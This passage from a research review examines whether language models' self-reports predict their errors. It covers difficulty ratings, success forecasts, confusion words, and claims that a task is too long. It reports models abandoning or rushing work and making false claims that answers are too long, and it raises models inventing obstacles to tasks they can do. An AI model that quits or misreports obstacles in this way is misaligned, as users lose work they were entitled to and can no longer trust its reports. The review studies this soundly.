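| Claude | 28.2 | 32.2 (0.323) | 35.2 (0.487) | 39.4 (0.594) | 37.4 (0.56) | 41.5 (0.579) |
| DeepSeek | 38.2 | 44.4 (0.424) | 45.7 (0.468) | 46.9 (0.546) | 46.2 (0.482) | 53.4 (0.479) |
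| Gemini | 52.4 | 52.5 (0.037) | 52.8 (0.06) | 53.0 (0.07) | 52.8 (0.05) | 53.2 (0.05) |
| Qwen | 27.7 | 29.0 (0.156) | 29.0 (0.179) | 29.4 (0.186) | 29.3 (0.185) | 29.3 (0.184) |
| Llama | 26.6 | 27.4 (0.126) | 27.8 (0.176) | 27.0 (0.060) | 27.7 (0.154) | 29.3 (0.184) |

Reflecting on effort instead of confidence raised accuracy by an average of 0.9 percentage points. Most of that came from Claude, which gained 4.2 points. Without Claude, the average gain was 0.2 points, and Llama did slightly worse. So effort's clear advantage over confidence after answering mostly disappears when a model has to decide beforehand whether to answer.

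Reflecting on all three looks better, but abstaining can't fully explain why. With an F1 of 0.479, DeepSeek could have reached at most 47.4% through abstaining alone, even if it would have got every skipped question wrong. The reported figure is 53.4%, so either the extra reflection also improved DeepSeek's answers or the figure is a mistake. The entries for Qwen and Llama in the same column are identical, which may be a copying error.

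Gemini's ratings before answering became more informative when it reflected on effort and ability, but it still hardly ever skipped the questions it would have got wrong. A user who saw those ratings could have used them better than Gemini did.

### Difficulty ratings on an economics exam

*Wrong and More Confident* tested 38 models on 60 graduate microeconomics problems, each with a single correct answer. Every problem came in a clean version and a version with a red herring, an irrelevant but plausible passage typically 37 words long. The models answered each version several times and rated its difficulty in separate calls.

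A model's rating of a problem correlated only weakly with its accuracy on that problem (−0.185), even though both varied widely. The ratings covered almost the whole scale, with an average of 5.88, and the problems ranged from one that the models nearly always solved to one that they almost never solved. The table divides the model-problem pairs into four groups by the rating of the clean version.

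| Difficulty rating | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy with red herring | Clean version never solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 to 4.0 | 66.6% | 49.0% | 14.2% |
| 4.2 to 6.5 | 67.7% | 53.4% | 12.8% |
| 6.6 to 7.5 | 59.4% | 49.1% | 20.4% |
| 7.6 to 9.5 | 38.1% | 32.0% | 42.3% |

Knowing only which of the four groups a problem fell into would predict failure on the clean version with an AUROC of about 0.60. Nearly all of that predictive value comes from the last group. A rating of 8 or 9 indicates a higher chance of failure, but a rating of 3 does not indicate a lower chance than a rating of 6.

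The red herring lowered accuracy by about 12 percentage points on average, and 37 of the 38 models did worse with it. Models that reason before answering lost about as much accuracy as models that don't. Going by the accuracies in the table, difficulty ratings that reflected this loss should have risen by roughly two points, but they fell by 0.181. The fall could be due to chance (p = 0.071), so it is weak evidence that the red herring lowered the ratings, but there is no evidence that the ratings reflected the added difficulty.

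The red herring also reduced accuracy more on problems that models had rated easy, by 17.6 points in the easiest group against 6.1 in the hardest. Part of this difference arises because a model that never solves the clean version can't do any worse with a red herring, which is the case for 42% of the pairs in the hardest group. Among pairs that the model solved at least half the time, the drop in accuracy shrinks by 0.9 percentage points for each extra point of rated difficulty, compared with 1.8 across all pairs, so the pattern may be real but is weaker than it first appears.

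### Why the two studies disagree

The most obvious difference is that Bhattacharyya and colleagues asked after the model had answered, whereas the models in the economics study saw only the problem. The questions used before and after the model answers can be very similar. In *Beyond Calibration* (2026), the early prompt tells the model not to solve the problem and to reflect on its chance of solving it. The later prompt shows the model its answer and asks for the chance that it is correct.

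*Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) compared models' confidence before and after answering, using 1,800 questions per domain. Confidence after answering was nearly always better calibrated and more predictive, though usually only modestly. The largest improvement was in math, where working through a problem can reveal difficulties that aren't apparent from the question. Graduate economics problems also require several steps of calculation, so the models would probably have rated them more accurately after answering. With only a modest improvement, those ratings would still fall well short of the AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.89 that ratings of effort and ability reached in Bhattacharyya and colleagues' test of four models.

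The mix of questions probably matters more. Bhattacharyya and colleagues pooled tasks from many domains, so part of their AUROCs may come from telling easy tasks from hard ones. The economics problems all come from one field and have a similar format, so this effect would be much smaller there. The economics result also combines ratings from 38 models, and a 6 from one model may mean the same as an 8 from another, which would weaken the correlation. Bhattacharyya and colleagues avoided this by computing a separate AUROC for each model.

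Effort also differs from difficulty. Difficulty usually describes how hard a problem is for a group of people or models that might attempt it. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026) defines it as the share of a reference group of models that answer incorrectly, so a strong model can correctly rate a problem's difficulty as 9 and then solve it. An effort rating is supposed to describe what one model did on one attempt. Bhattacharyya and colleagues report that larger models gave lower effort ratings for the same tasks, and that the ratings stayed useful after adjustment for length and outside ratings of difficulty.

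No experiment has separated these explanations. Such an experiment would need the same models to rate both effort and difficulty, before and after answering, on questions from one field and from many. The abstention results suggest that asking about effort instead of confidence would not be enough. Most of the models Bhattacharyya and colleagues tested did little better when they reflected on effort before answering than when they reflected on confidence.

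### Forecasts before coding tasks

Asking a model for its chance of success avoids the vagueness of "effort" and "difficulty". In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models for such forecasts on 1,140 short Python tasks. The model saw each task, gave a percentage and attempted the task separately. The researchers switched off extended reasoning because a model could otherwise solve the task in its hidden reasoning and then rate a finished answer instead of forecasting.

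Every model overestimated its success rate, even with a warning in the prompt that a wrong prediction could lead to "a very costly mistake". Most models' predictions separated the tasks they would solve from the ones they wouldn't better than chance. Newer and larger models from OpenAI and Meta were no better at this than older ones. The Claude models became less overconfident as their general ability rose, and their AUROCs apparently rose too.

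In a second experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered each model nine coding contracts in a row. The model could accept or decline each one, earning $1 for a correct program and losing $1 for an incorrect one, and it saw the results of its earlier contracts. The model could solve half of the tasks, so accepting everything would earn nothing on average, while a perfect forecaster would earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered.

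Claude Sonnet 3.5 accepted too many contracts at first, but by the fifth it was accepting about half. Its profits rose even though its forecasts got no better at separating the tasks it could solve from the ones it couldn't. It already had some ability to tell them apart, and it began to use that ability when it became more cautious. In an invented example, a model can fulfill half the contracts it is offered, earning $1 for each success and losing $1 for each failure. If it accepts 70% of the contracts it can fulfill and 30% of the others, it makes 0.5 × 0.7 − 0.5 × 0.3, or 20 cents, per offer. If it accepts nearly all of them, its gains and losses nearly cancel, however well it can tell them apart. GPT 4.1 went on accepting nearly as many contracts as before, and its profit stayed around zero.

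Even after repeated failures, every model's average forecast stayed above the true rate of 50%. Sonnet's acceptance rate fell much more than its forecasts did.

Barkan and colleagues found that each model's decisions fit its forecasts closely, as if it accepted contracts whenever its forecast was above some threshold. They take this as evidence that models report their confidence reliably. The response format weakens that evidence, because the model had to write its forecast and then its decision on the same line. After writing "30%", a model may write "no" to match, even if the 30% didn't reflect its confidence.

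The choice of tasks also limits what the contract experiment can show about self-knowledge. To give every model the same contracts, the researchers used 271 tasks that all the models had solved and 193 that all had failed. (They adjusted the selection for two models released later.) A model could therefore forecast well using only information about which tasks are hard for language models in general, with nothing specific to itself.

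### Forecasts during and after long tasks

Barkan and colleagues tested whether a model's forecasts improve as it works on a task and sees its progress. They used 499 real software problems from the SWE-bench Verified benchmark, giving an agent up to 70 steps to fix each reported fault. The agent estimated its chance of success after every step and gave a final estimate after submitting the fix.

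Of the ten models, only GPT-4o became much less overconfident as it worked through a task, while the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident. Only four models, all from OpenAI, separated successes from failures significantly better in their final forecasts than in their first. Sonnet's forecasts improved at first because its confidence rose quickly on tasks it went on to solve. Its confidence then rose gradually on the tasks it was failing too, and by the late steps its forecasts were less informative than at the start. Models that reasoned at length did no better than the others.

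Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, ran a similar experiment on 100 harder software tasks, but had a second copy of the model make the forecast. In one condition, it made the forecast before the work began and could read the code but not run it. In another, it made the forecast afterwards and could read the proposed change. In a third, it first had to look for bugs in the change.

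| | GPT-5.2 Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average forecast, before | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Average forecast, after | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Average forecast, after looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC, before | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC, after | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC, after looking for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

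All three models were very overconfident. Seeing the finished work didn't help them spot failures, and the AUROC was slightly lower than before the work began, though with only 100 tasks these differences could easily be chance. One failed task, adding a dark-mode setting to a web browser, shows how a finished solution could mislead. Before the work, one model estimated a 45% chance of success because an agent would have to know the exact name of a setting in another program. After reading a sensible-looking change, it estimated 82%.

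Looking for bugs made the forecasts less overconfident, but GPT's forecasts fell about equally for good and bad changes. Someone who knew that GPT tends to be overconfident could have done the same by subtracting a fixed amount. Claude's and Gemini's forecasts fell more for bad changes, as they should if the check is useful, but this difference could be due to chance.

Kaddour and colleagues also asked for forecasts when the work was a quarter, half and three quarters done. Claude's average forecast fell from 58% to 37% and then to 17%, which was below its true success rate. A falling forecast was not a sign of failure, because forecasts fell on nearly every task, and fell slightly more on the tasks Claude solved (46 points) than on those it failed (38 points).

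A separate copy of the model made these forecasts, so they can't be used to test whether a model monitors its own processing. The copy could read only what the working agent had written, not the agent's activations. In Barkan and colleagues' experiment, the agent forecast its own success as it worked and was also overconfident.

Final ratings can predict errors much better on other kinds of long tasks. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, had five open models answer obscure questions with a search engine, along with a set of expert exam questions, and state their confidence at every step. The average AUROC was at most 0.60 halfway through, still below 0.70 after 90% of the steps, and 0.85 at the last step.

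Li and colleagues attribute the late jump to changes of plan. In one run, an agent had to find a headmaster who taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. Its confidence drifted down from 70% to 55% over four searches. The first three used only part of the description, but the fourth combined all the main clues and led to a page about the right person. The agent's confidence then jumped to 85%. The early ratings applied to searches that the agent later abandoned. On the main set of search questions, 87% of runs contained at least one such change of plan. Confidence was almost unrelated to the final result before the last change and more clearly related afterwards.

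A search question of this kind also gives the agent unusually good evidence at the end, because anyone who reads the transcript can tell whether it has found a person who fits all the clues. A software change may look right and still fail tests that the agent never sees. This difference probably explains much of the gap between the AUROC of 0.85 here and the near-chance results in Kaddour and colleagues' study. A high AUROC at the end of a search shows that the final rating is useful, but not that the model has any special knowledge of itself. Li and colleagues recommend using the final rating to decide whether to start again, which worked better in their tests than interrupting an agent when its confidence dropped.

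### A questionnaire and a sorting test

General statements about ability are less useful than ratings of particular answers. Jackson, Jensen and colleagues (2025), in *Simulated Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, gave ten models the General Self-Efficacy Scale, in which people rate ten statements such as "I can solve most problems if I invest the necessary effort" from 1 to 4. The models filled it in once without any other questions and again after three questions of one kind (math, common sense or summarizing).

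When the researchers gave the models the questionnaire three times, 95% of the ratings were identical on all three runs. But the scores had little to do with performance. Every model got all the math and common-sense questions right, yet their total scores after the math questions ranged from 18 to 31 out of 40. Grok 4 scored 31 in every condition, even after making mistakes in its summaries. One Qwen model scored 10, the lowest possible total, when it had no task first, and 30 after the math questions. It explained its low scores by saying that a language model can't make an effort.

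Jackson and colleagues could hardly have found a link between self-assessment and errors, because they used only nine task questions and the models scored perfectly on six of them. But equally accurate models assessed themselves very differently, which suggests that the questionnaire mainly measures how willing a model is to describe itself in human terms.

A memory experiment in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) found something similar for ratings of single answers. Models had to tell items they had read from items they had generated, then rate their confidence from 1 to 6. When the test came after a delay, confidence varied with the model and the test conditions but was practically the same for right and wrong answers. In an earlier experiment without the delay, confidence was higher for right answers.

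Asking a model to rank questions by difficulty avoids the problem of how it uses a number scale. In *The Self-Execution Benchmark*, Ezra, Weizman and Azaria (2025) gave models 250 groups of four multiple-choice questions and asked them to rank each group from easiest to hardest for themselves. The larger models ordered about 70% of the pairs correctly and the smaller ones about 60% (guessing would give 50%). Models with extended reasoning did no better than models without it (68.3% against 68.7%).

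These scores measure how well models predict errors less than they seem to, because for most pairs the test was whether a model could predict which of its answers would be longer. Ezra and colleagues counted a question as harder if the model got it wrong, but when the model got both questions in a pair right, they counted the one that took more tokens to answer as harder. The models they compared for reasoning answered 80 to 88% of the questions correctly, so only a fifth to a third of the pairs would contain one right and one wrong answer.

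### Newer models

Most of these models date from 2025 or early 2026. Newer ones are far more capable but still overconfident. In *Blind Spots* (2026), models forecast their success on command-line tasks. GLM-5.2, the largest model in the comparison, overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points on one benchmark and 15 on a harder one. Two small models overestimated theirs by 22 and 38 points on the first benchmark and by 24 and 41 on the second. All of them gave lower forecasts for the harder benchmark, but their forecasts fell less than their actual success rates.

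Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra on unsolved mathematics problems. In August 2026 the model listed 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and gave a forecast for each. It then worked on them for about three weeks, and a proof checker verified its solutions. The researchers removed 13 problems that turned out to be already solved or badly stated in the list.

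The model solved 9 of the remaining 87, or 10.3%. Its average forecast was 61.7%, or about 54 solutions. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by forecasting 50% every time. Some of this overconfidence comes from how the model chose the problems. If it picks the conjectures that look most promising from a large set, it will tend to pick ones whose chances it has overestimated. But that alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Khaitan and colleagues found that the model often mistook a plausible way of reducing the conjecture to another problem for a full proof.

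The forecasts still ranked the conjectures fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.714. The model solved 4 of the 17 conjectures with forecasts of 75% or more, compared with 5 of the other 70. A mathematician with limited time would do well to start with the first group. But with only nine successes, the true AUROC could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.9. The uncertainty is even larger because several of the solved conjectures were closely related and were solved by the same argument.

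Researchers can also ask newer agents to forecast how long a task will take them, which is close to forecasting effort but can be checked against the time actually taken. *AgentTime* (2026) did this with GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 on programming tasks. Sol usually stopped after about half an hour, however complex the task was, while Opus worked for longer, with a median of 93 minutes, and varied its time more with the task. Both tended to forecast more time than they needed, although a forecast of thirty minutes would usually have been about right for Sol. Giving the agents more information about a task beforehand didn't consistently make their forecasts more accurate, and it made Sol's even longer.

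## Unprompted statements of confusion and giving up on long tasks

In ordinary use, a chatbot may remark in its reasoning that "this is tricky", or say that a task is too long to finish, without being asked to rate its effort. These unprompted self-reports are easy to collect because they are already in the text, but they are harder to interpret than ratings. A longer text contains more remarks of every kind, and a model that gives up will fail even if it could have succeeded.

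### Confusion words and the length problem

*Active Confusion Expression in Large Language Models* (Du, Hou and colleagues, 2025) tested DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, which writes out long reasoning before it answers, on stories about what people know. In a typical story, someone leaves the room, someone else moves an apple from the refrigerator to a basket, and the model has to work out where the first person thinks the apple is. When a story had many characters and events, the model's reasoning often went in circles and contained words such as "tricky" and "confused". The researchers counted these words in 100 correct and 100 wrong answers. The wrong answers contained clearly more of them and were also longer.

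The counts are raw totals, so the extra length could explain some or all of the difference. If a model wrote "tricky" once every 1,000 words, however well it was doing, correct answers with 2,000 words of reasoning would contain the word twice on average, and wrong answers with 6,000 words would contain it six times. Recording only whether a word appears doesn't solve the problem. If the model wrote "confused" at random once every 5,000 words on average, the word would appear in about 33% of the shorter answers and 70% of the longer ones.

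Researchers can adjust for length by dividing the counts by the number of words or by comparing only answers of similar length. Dividing makes a single clear statement, such as "I can't solve this", count for little in a long text. If a model writes more because it is stuck, either method removes part of the signal. For predicting errors, the fairest test is whether the words improve on a prediction based on length alone. Hathidara tested an agent's stated confidence this way, but Du and colleagues don't report such a test.

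They tested whether confusion words mark a good moment to intervene. Whenever a smaller version of the model wrote one of 15 such words, a program stopped it and inserted a summary of where every person and object was, up to three times per question. On Hi-ToM, the test with the most complicated stories, accuracy rose from 69.3% to 76.7%. Interrupting at words such as "wait" and "check" raised it to only 72.7%, and at words such as "alternatively" to 74.0%.

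Confusion words may therefore be a slightly better trigger, but an interruption that shortens the reasoning could also raise accuracy just by letting the model finish. The researchers capped the output at 8,192 tokens, and without interruptions the model used an average of 7,541, so many of its answers must have come close to the cap or hit it. The trigger that raised accuracy the most also shortened the reasoning the most, to an average of 4,993 tokens.

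### Expressions of doubt and question difficulty

Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, examined both length and question difficulty. They collected 15,282 answers from 15 open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, on six tests of logic, math and knowledge, some of which included images. GPT-4o read each answer and marked which of nine behaviors it contained. One was admitting uncertainty, for instance by writing "I'm confused". For each behavior, the researchers computed a number that they call lift:

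lift = accuracy when the behavior is present − accuracy when it is absent

Reasoning models admitted uncertainty in 25 to 85% of their answers, depending on the test, compared with 4 to 28% for similar models without reasoning training. The researchers also had a small Qwen model attempt 250 math problems eight times each. They compared attempts at the same problem to see whether the admissions marked bad attempts or only hard questions. The table gives the lift in percentage points.

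| Behavior | All text-only answers | Same problem, reasoning version | Same problem, non-reasoning version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admits uncertainty | −13.9 | +0.6 | −9.4 |
| Considers alternatives | +1.0 | +4.8 | +2.8 |
| Corrects an earlier step | +12.4 | +26.7 | +7.8 |
| Confidence fits the reasoning | +79.6 | +30.5 | +51.8 |

Across all the text-only answers, admissions of uncertainty went with lower accuracy. Length doesn't explain this, because the behaviors ranked in much the same order among answers of similar length. Difficulty appears to explain it for the reasoning version of Qwen, whose admissions had practically no relation to success when attempts at the same problem were compared. A user could infer from them that the problem is probably hard, but not that this attempt has gone wrong. The non-reasoning version admitted uncertainty more often in attempts that failed.

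Answers that included a correction were more likely to be right. When the reasoning version revised an earlier step, it was 26.7 points more likely to be right than in its other attempts at the same problem. Among all answers in which GPT-4o found at least one fault, those with a correction were right 39 points more often. A user who treated every "wait, that's wrong" as a warning would often distrust the better attempts.

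In the table's strongest result, answers were right 99.6% of the time when GPT-4o judged that the model's confidence fit its reasoning. But GPT-4o was given the right answer, so it could easily mark a confident answer as overconfident because the answer was wrong. Nyandwi and colleagues found that this judgment was rare for answers that were right by luck, which suggests that it reflects more than correctness. Even so, the same judgment can't be made about an answer whose correctness is unknown, which makes the result much less useful.

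These models are small, and larger ones express uncertainty less often. On visual math problems, 66.7% of answers from a reasoning model with 2 billion parameters expressed uncertainty, compared with 43.7% from one with 32 billion. The behaviors ranked in the same order in the visible answers of seven frontier models on expert science questions.

### Phrases that mark unsolved questions

In *Stop Before You Fail*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2025) report a much stronger link between expressed doubt and wrong answers. They tested four open reasoning models, mainly on competition math. For each model, they listed confident phrases, such as "no mistake" and "exactly", and uncertain ones, such as "I'm stuck" and "not sure". When uncertain phrases were more frequent near the end of the reasoning, the final answer was wrong every time. When confident phrases were more frequent, it was right 80 to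 98% of the time, depending on the model.

Doubt at the end is easy to explain, because by then the model has often just failed to find an answer that works. To look for earlier signs, the researchers divided each piece of reasoning into 50 equal stages and computed the density of both kinds of phrase in each stage, which deals with much of the length problem. Their main score after s stages is:

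score = number of stages so far in which uncertain phrases are denser ÷ s

A score above a set threshold predicts failure. The researchers used separate sets of questions to choose the phrases, set the thresholds and test the result, and the score classified 86% of the test questions correctly. For one model, it was already accurate after 2% of the reasoning. A live monitor would need another way to measure progress, though, because the length of the reasoning is unknown until it ends.

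"Unsolvable" here means only that a particular model did not solve the question under particular settings. The contests the questions came from differed in difficulty, but predicting solvability from the contest alone was only 63 to 67% accurate, so the phrases contain information beyond which contest a question came from. They may still mainly reflect which questions are hard within each contest. Zhang and colleagues ran the models so that they gave one fixed answer per question, and therefore could not compare good and bad attempts at the same question, as Nyandwi and colleagues did.

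Many of the phrases are not self-reports. The uncertain list includes "approximately", and the confident list includes "therefore" and "satisfies". A contest problem usually has an exact answer, so a model that resorts to approximating has probably failed to derive it. The researchers chose phrases that predicted correctness, whether or not those phrases described the model's state. When the researchers removed the generic phrases, average accuracy fell from 85% to 75%.

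The score was mostly less accurate on expert science questions, at 71 to 88%. On coding problems it was 97 to 100% accurate after the first 2% of the reasoning. Such high accuracy is hard to believe for a score based on a list of phrases, and may come from some peculiarity of the test.

The two studies also measure different things. Nyandwi and colleagues flag an answer if it expresses doubt anywhere, and on some tests most answers from reasoning models do. Zhang and colleagues weigh doubt against confidence throughout the text, using phrases selected for each model. A single "I'm not sure" is therefore weak evidence of an error. Doubt that persists and outweighs confidence is a better warning, at least on contest math.

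### Words about thinking in classroom coding

Words that sound like self-reports may not refer to the model. In *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right* (Ahtisham, Vanacore and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 classified what teachers said in math lessons, using categories such as restating a student's answer and pressing a student for reasoning. The prompt asked the models to explain each choice briefly, but not to describe their own state.

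The researchers compared 30,300 classifications with those of trained educators. Hedging words such as "might" and "could", and words such as "think" and "realize", were more common in explanations of wrong classifications. These explanations were also longer in most categories, but the researchers measured how often the words appeared per 100 words, so the extra length doesn't account for the result.

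In Ahtisham and colleagues' examples, words like "think" are better read as descriptions of the classroom. The researchers interpret them as a model narrating its own thoughts when it lacks evidence. But in one wrong explanation, the teacher prompts the students to explain "their thinking". In another, which the researchers present as leaked uncertainty, "might" is part of a paraphrase of a student's question about whether a measurement gives the whole volume of a floating object.

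Such words can still predict errors. A model that mistakes a general question for a request to justify an answer tends to write about "thinking" and "thoughts", whereas a correct explanation more often contains "justify" or "because". A program that saw only the words of the explanations distinguished right classifications from wrong ones with 81% accuracy. That figure may be somewhat too high, because the random split could put different models' explanations of the same remark into both the training and the test data. A developer can use these words to find errors even if they aren't about the model, but anyone looking for evidence of self-monitoring would first have to separate "I think" from "the student thinks".

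### Stopping early for lack of space

The claim that a task is too long to finish is more specific than calling the task "tricky", and often easier to check. Agents that work for hours fill up their context window, the maximum amount of text a model can take in at once, including its own output. Cognition's *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) reports that as the window filled up, the model, running in the company's coding agent Devin, began to summarize its progress and hurry to finish. It took shortcuts or left tasks incomplete even when it had plenty of room left. Agents' forecasts of success on coding tasks tend to be too optimistic, but this model consistently underestimated how many tokens it had left, and gave very precise but wrong estimates.

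Cognition called the behavior "context anxiety", a name Igbinedion and colleagues later adopted. The agent wrote more notes as it got closer to the context limit, and in some cases it used more tokens on summaries than on solving the problem. These notes and summaries took up some of the context that seemed to be running out.

Instructions at the start of the prompt didn't stop the agent from finishing early, so Cognition repeated them at the end. It then found a simpler solution, which was to switch on a version of the model with a one-million-token window but cap the agent's use at 200,000 tokens. With this setting the agent worked normally. Since the cap still limited the usable space, the larger window probably changed the model's estimate of how much space remained. If so, the early finishes came from a wrong estimate, not from a lack of ability. Cognition gives no figures, so the size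 of the effect is unknown.

Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* also describes Sonnet 4.5 finishing tasks too early as it approached the limit of its context window. Anthropic found that freeing up space by replacing the earlier conversation with a summary wasn't enough. Its engineers had to clear the window and pass the work to a fresh agent with notes on what to do next. This suggests that a lack of space was not the only cause. Anthropic uses the behavior as an example of an assumption that can go out of date as models improve, so newer models may not share it.

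### Declining to write out the Tower of Hanoi

The Tower of Hanoi experiment by Igbinedion and colleagues allows a closer check, because the puzzle determines how long the answer has to be. The researchers used other language models as judges to find statements in the reasoning that the full answer would be too long to write out, and told the judges to ignore remarks that the puzzle was merely difficult. They called a failure "anxiety-driven" if the model had made such a statement and "capability-driven" if it had tried and got the answer wrong. The table shows how the six models failed and how accurate they were on larger puzzles.

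| Model | Failures with a "too long" statement | Accuracy, 7 disks | Accuracy, 8 disks | Accuracy, 10 disks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 73.4% | 74% | 41% | 8% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.3% | 60% | 29% | 5% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 41.6% | 66% | 34% | 7% |
| o4 Mini | 19.7% | 83% | 61% | 22% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.7% | 82% | 55% | 16% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.1% | 52% | 22% | 3% |

Claude Sonnet 3.7 and DeepSeek R1 declined nearly all of the largest puzzles, while Gemini almost always tried and failed. Gemini did worse than DeepSeek R1 at each of these sizes, which suggests that declining wasn't the main reason for low accuracy and that DeepSeek R1 would have failed many of the puzzles it declined. This isn't conclusive, because the two models differ in other ways. Some of DeepSeek R1's statements were also close to the truth. By the researchers' figures, it needs about 53,000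 tokens for a twelve-disk answer, and its output limit was 60,000, which leaves fewer than 7,000 for the reasoning that the prompt also asked for.

Statements that an answer was too long were rare in the output of Sonnet 4.5, the model in Cognition's account. Hurrying to finish a long session and declining to print a long list may therefore be separate behaviors, although the same name is used for both.

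The classification is also noisy. Three people labeled 50 pieces of reasoning, and the panel of judge models flagged 21% of the pieces they had labeled as free of such statements and missed 20% of the pieces that contained one. The low percentages for Gemini and Sonnet 4.5 could all be false alarms.

Igbinedion and colleagues argue that models give up because they overestimate how many tokens an answer needs. To test this, they showed each model its own finished answer, asked how many tokens the answer contained, and divided the estimate by the true number. Models that had made a "too long" statement overestimated by about 24%, and the others underestimated by about 19%.

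This is weak evidence for the explanation, because the model gave its estimate after it had finished, so it was estimating the length of an existing text rather than predicting how long a solution would be. If a model declined and wrote only a few lines, the estimate applies to those lines. Models may also overestimate the length of short texts and underestimate that of long ones, which could produce the same pattern. A better test would be to ask the model for an estimate before it starts and compare that with the length of a full solution.

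Among correct answers, those with a "too long" statement used about 2,300 more tokens, an increase of 54%. The researchers attribute the extra tokens to context anxiety. But the number of moves in the shortest solution is fixed, so most of the extra tokens are probably in the reasoning. The result may be another case of the length problem, since longer reasoning has more chances to contain a remark about length.

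The researchers repeated the experiment with a second task, finding the shortest path through a grid. Responses stating that the answer was too long were again less accurate, although the researchers don't adjust this comparison for difficulty. These statements were false, because even by the researchers' generous estimate the largest grid needs about 7,000 tokens, far below every model's limit. A false claim about length can still help predict failure, perhaps because models make it when they have difficulty for some other reason. Correct answers with such a statement were shorter than those without one, the opposite of the Tower of Hanoi result, so the supposed loss of efficiency did not appear on this task.

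### Training a model not to give up

Igbinedion and colleagues then trained a smaller open model, GPT-OSS-20B, on reasoning that reached correct answers and contained no "too long" statements, some of it from stronger models. They trained on puzzles with even numbers of disks and tested on odd numbers, with 30 puzzles of each size. They trained a control model on correct reasoning that could include such statements.

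| | 3 disks | 5 disks | 7 disks |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Too long" statements, before training | 5% | 28% | 63% |
| "Too long" statements, after training | 2% | 12% | 34% |
| Accuracy, before training | 96.7% | 76.7% | 3.3% |
| Accuracy, after training | 96.7% | 83.3% | 6.7% |
| Accuracy, control | 93.3% | 46.7% | 0% |

A seven-disk answer needs only about 1,700 tokens, so the untrained model's statements about length were clearly false. Training cut these statements by almost half, but the model solved only two of 30 seven-disk puzzles, up from one. It now reasoned at length and still failed. At this size, the model had mostly been giving up on puzzles it would have failed anyway.

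The five-disk results are stronger evidence that the habit does harm. Training on correct reasoning without the filter lowered accuracy by 30 points, so learning from examples that complain about length apparently matters. However, the filtered training raised accuracy by only two puzzles, which could be chance. The trained model also solved 30% of the smallest grids, up from 3.3%, even though its training data contained no grid puzzles. The control reached 23.3%, so most of that gain came from learning from correct reasoning in general.

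### When a report causes the failure it predicts

A model that says a task is too long and then stops causes the failure that its statement predicts. In a hypothetical example, a model is given 100 puzzles that are all equally hard for it. It picks 30 at random, says they are too long and skips them, then tries the other 70 and solves half. As a predictor of failure, the statement has an AUROC of 0.73, even though it contains no information about which puzzles the model could solve.

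The model and the size of the puzzle are the same throughout the example, so adjusting for them would not remove this effect. The gap of 15.3 percentage points that Igbinedion and colleagues found after such an adjustment therefore can't show either that the models had judged their abilities correctly or that they were wrong to stop.

Expressing doubt may also hurt a model that keeps going. In a preliminary experiment, Nyandwi and colleagues told a small reasoning model to express doubt at every step, even when it was fairly confident. Its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 80.2% on one set of math problems and from 58.4% to 46.3% on another. Because the model was following an instruction, its doubt could not have come from noticing its own errors. The instruction also changed other features of the reasoning, which might explain the drop.

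A monitoring program can have the same effect as giving up. Zhang and colleagues' monitor stops a model when phrases in its reasoning predict failure, tells it that the question is beyond its ability, and asks for a short outline instead of a solution. On questions that the models would have got wrong, this saved 38 to 80% of the tokens under a 4,096-token limit. But one of the four models also abandoned 3% of the questions that it would have got right. Anyone who saw only the results with the monitor running would count these as correct predictions of failure.

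A model could also invent an obstacle to a task that it is able to do. Both mistaken and invented reports can be checked by having the model continue. Each time a model reports that a task is too long, a program could choose at random whether to let it stop or tell it to carry on. If the continued attempts succeed as often as attempts at the same task without such a report, the reports contain no information about the model's chances. If they succeed less often, the reports do predict failure, and the size of the difference shows how strongly. Telling a model to continue might itself help or hurt, so the program should give the same instruction in some of the attempts without a report.

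## Reports that a request is ambiguous

Researchers can check a model's statement that a request is unclear against the request itself. But "unclear" can mean three different things.

A request that a model reports as ambiguous may have several readings. *What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of asking who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*. The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 film, and the question doesn't specify which film. The request may instead lack information that the task needs. In one task from *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026), an agent has to count "quick pit stops", but nothing defines how short a quick stop is. Or the request may have only one answer, but one that is hard to work out. For example, if the day two days after the day before yesterday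 is Tuesday, tomorrow must be Wednesday. CogLoadBench's prompts with "the latter" are also of this kind.

A user can clarify which film they mean or what counts as a quick stop. The puzzle about Tuesday needs no clarification, so a model that calls it ambiguous is wrong.

### Planting ambiguity in a clear request

Researchers usually test whether models notice ambiguity by taking a clear request, removing or blurring one element, and keeping the original as a control. *ClarEval* (2026) does this to coding tasks by leaving out the goal, removing a constraint, or replacing a precise term with a vague one. A model that recognizes the ambiguity should say that the altered version is ambiguous or ask a clarifying question, and should do neither for the original.

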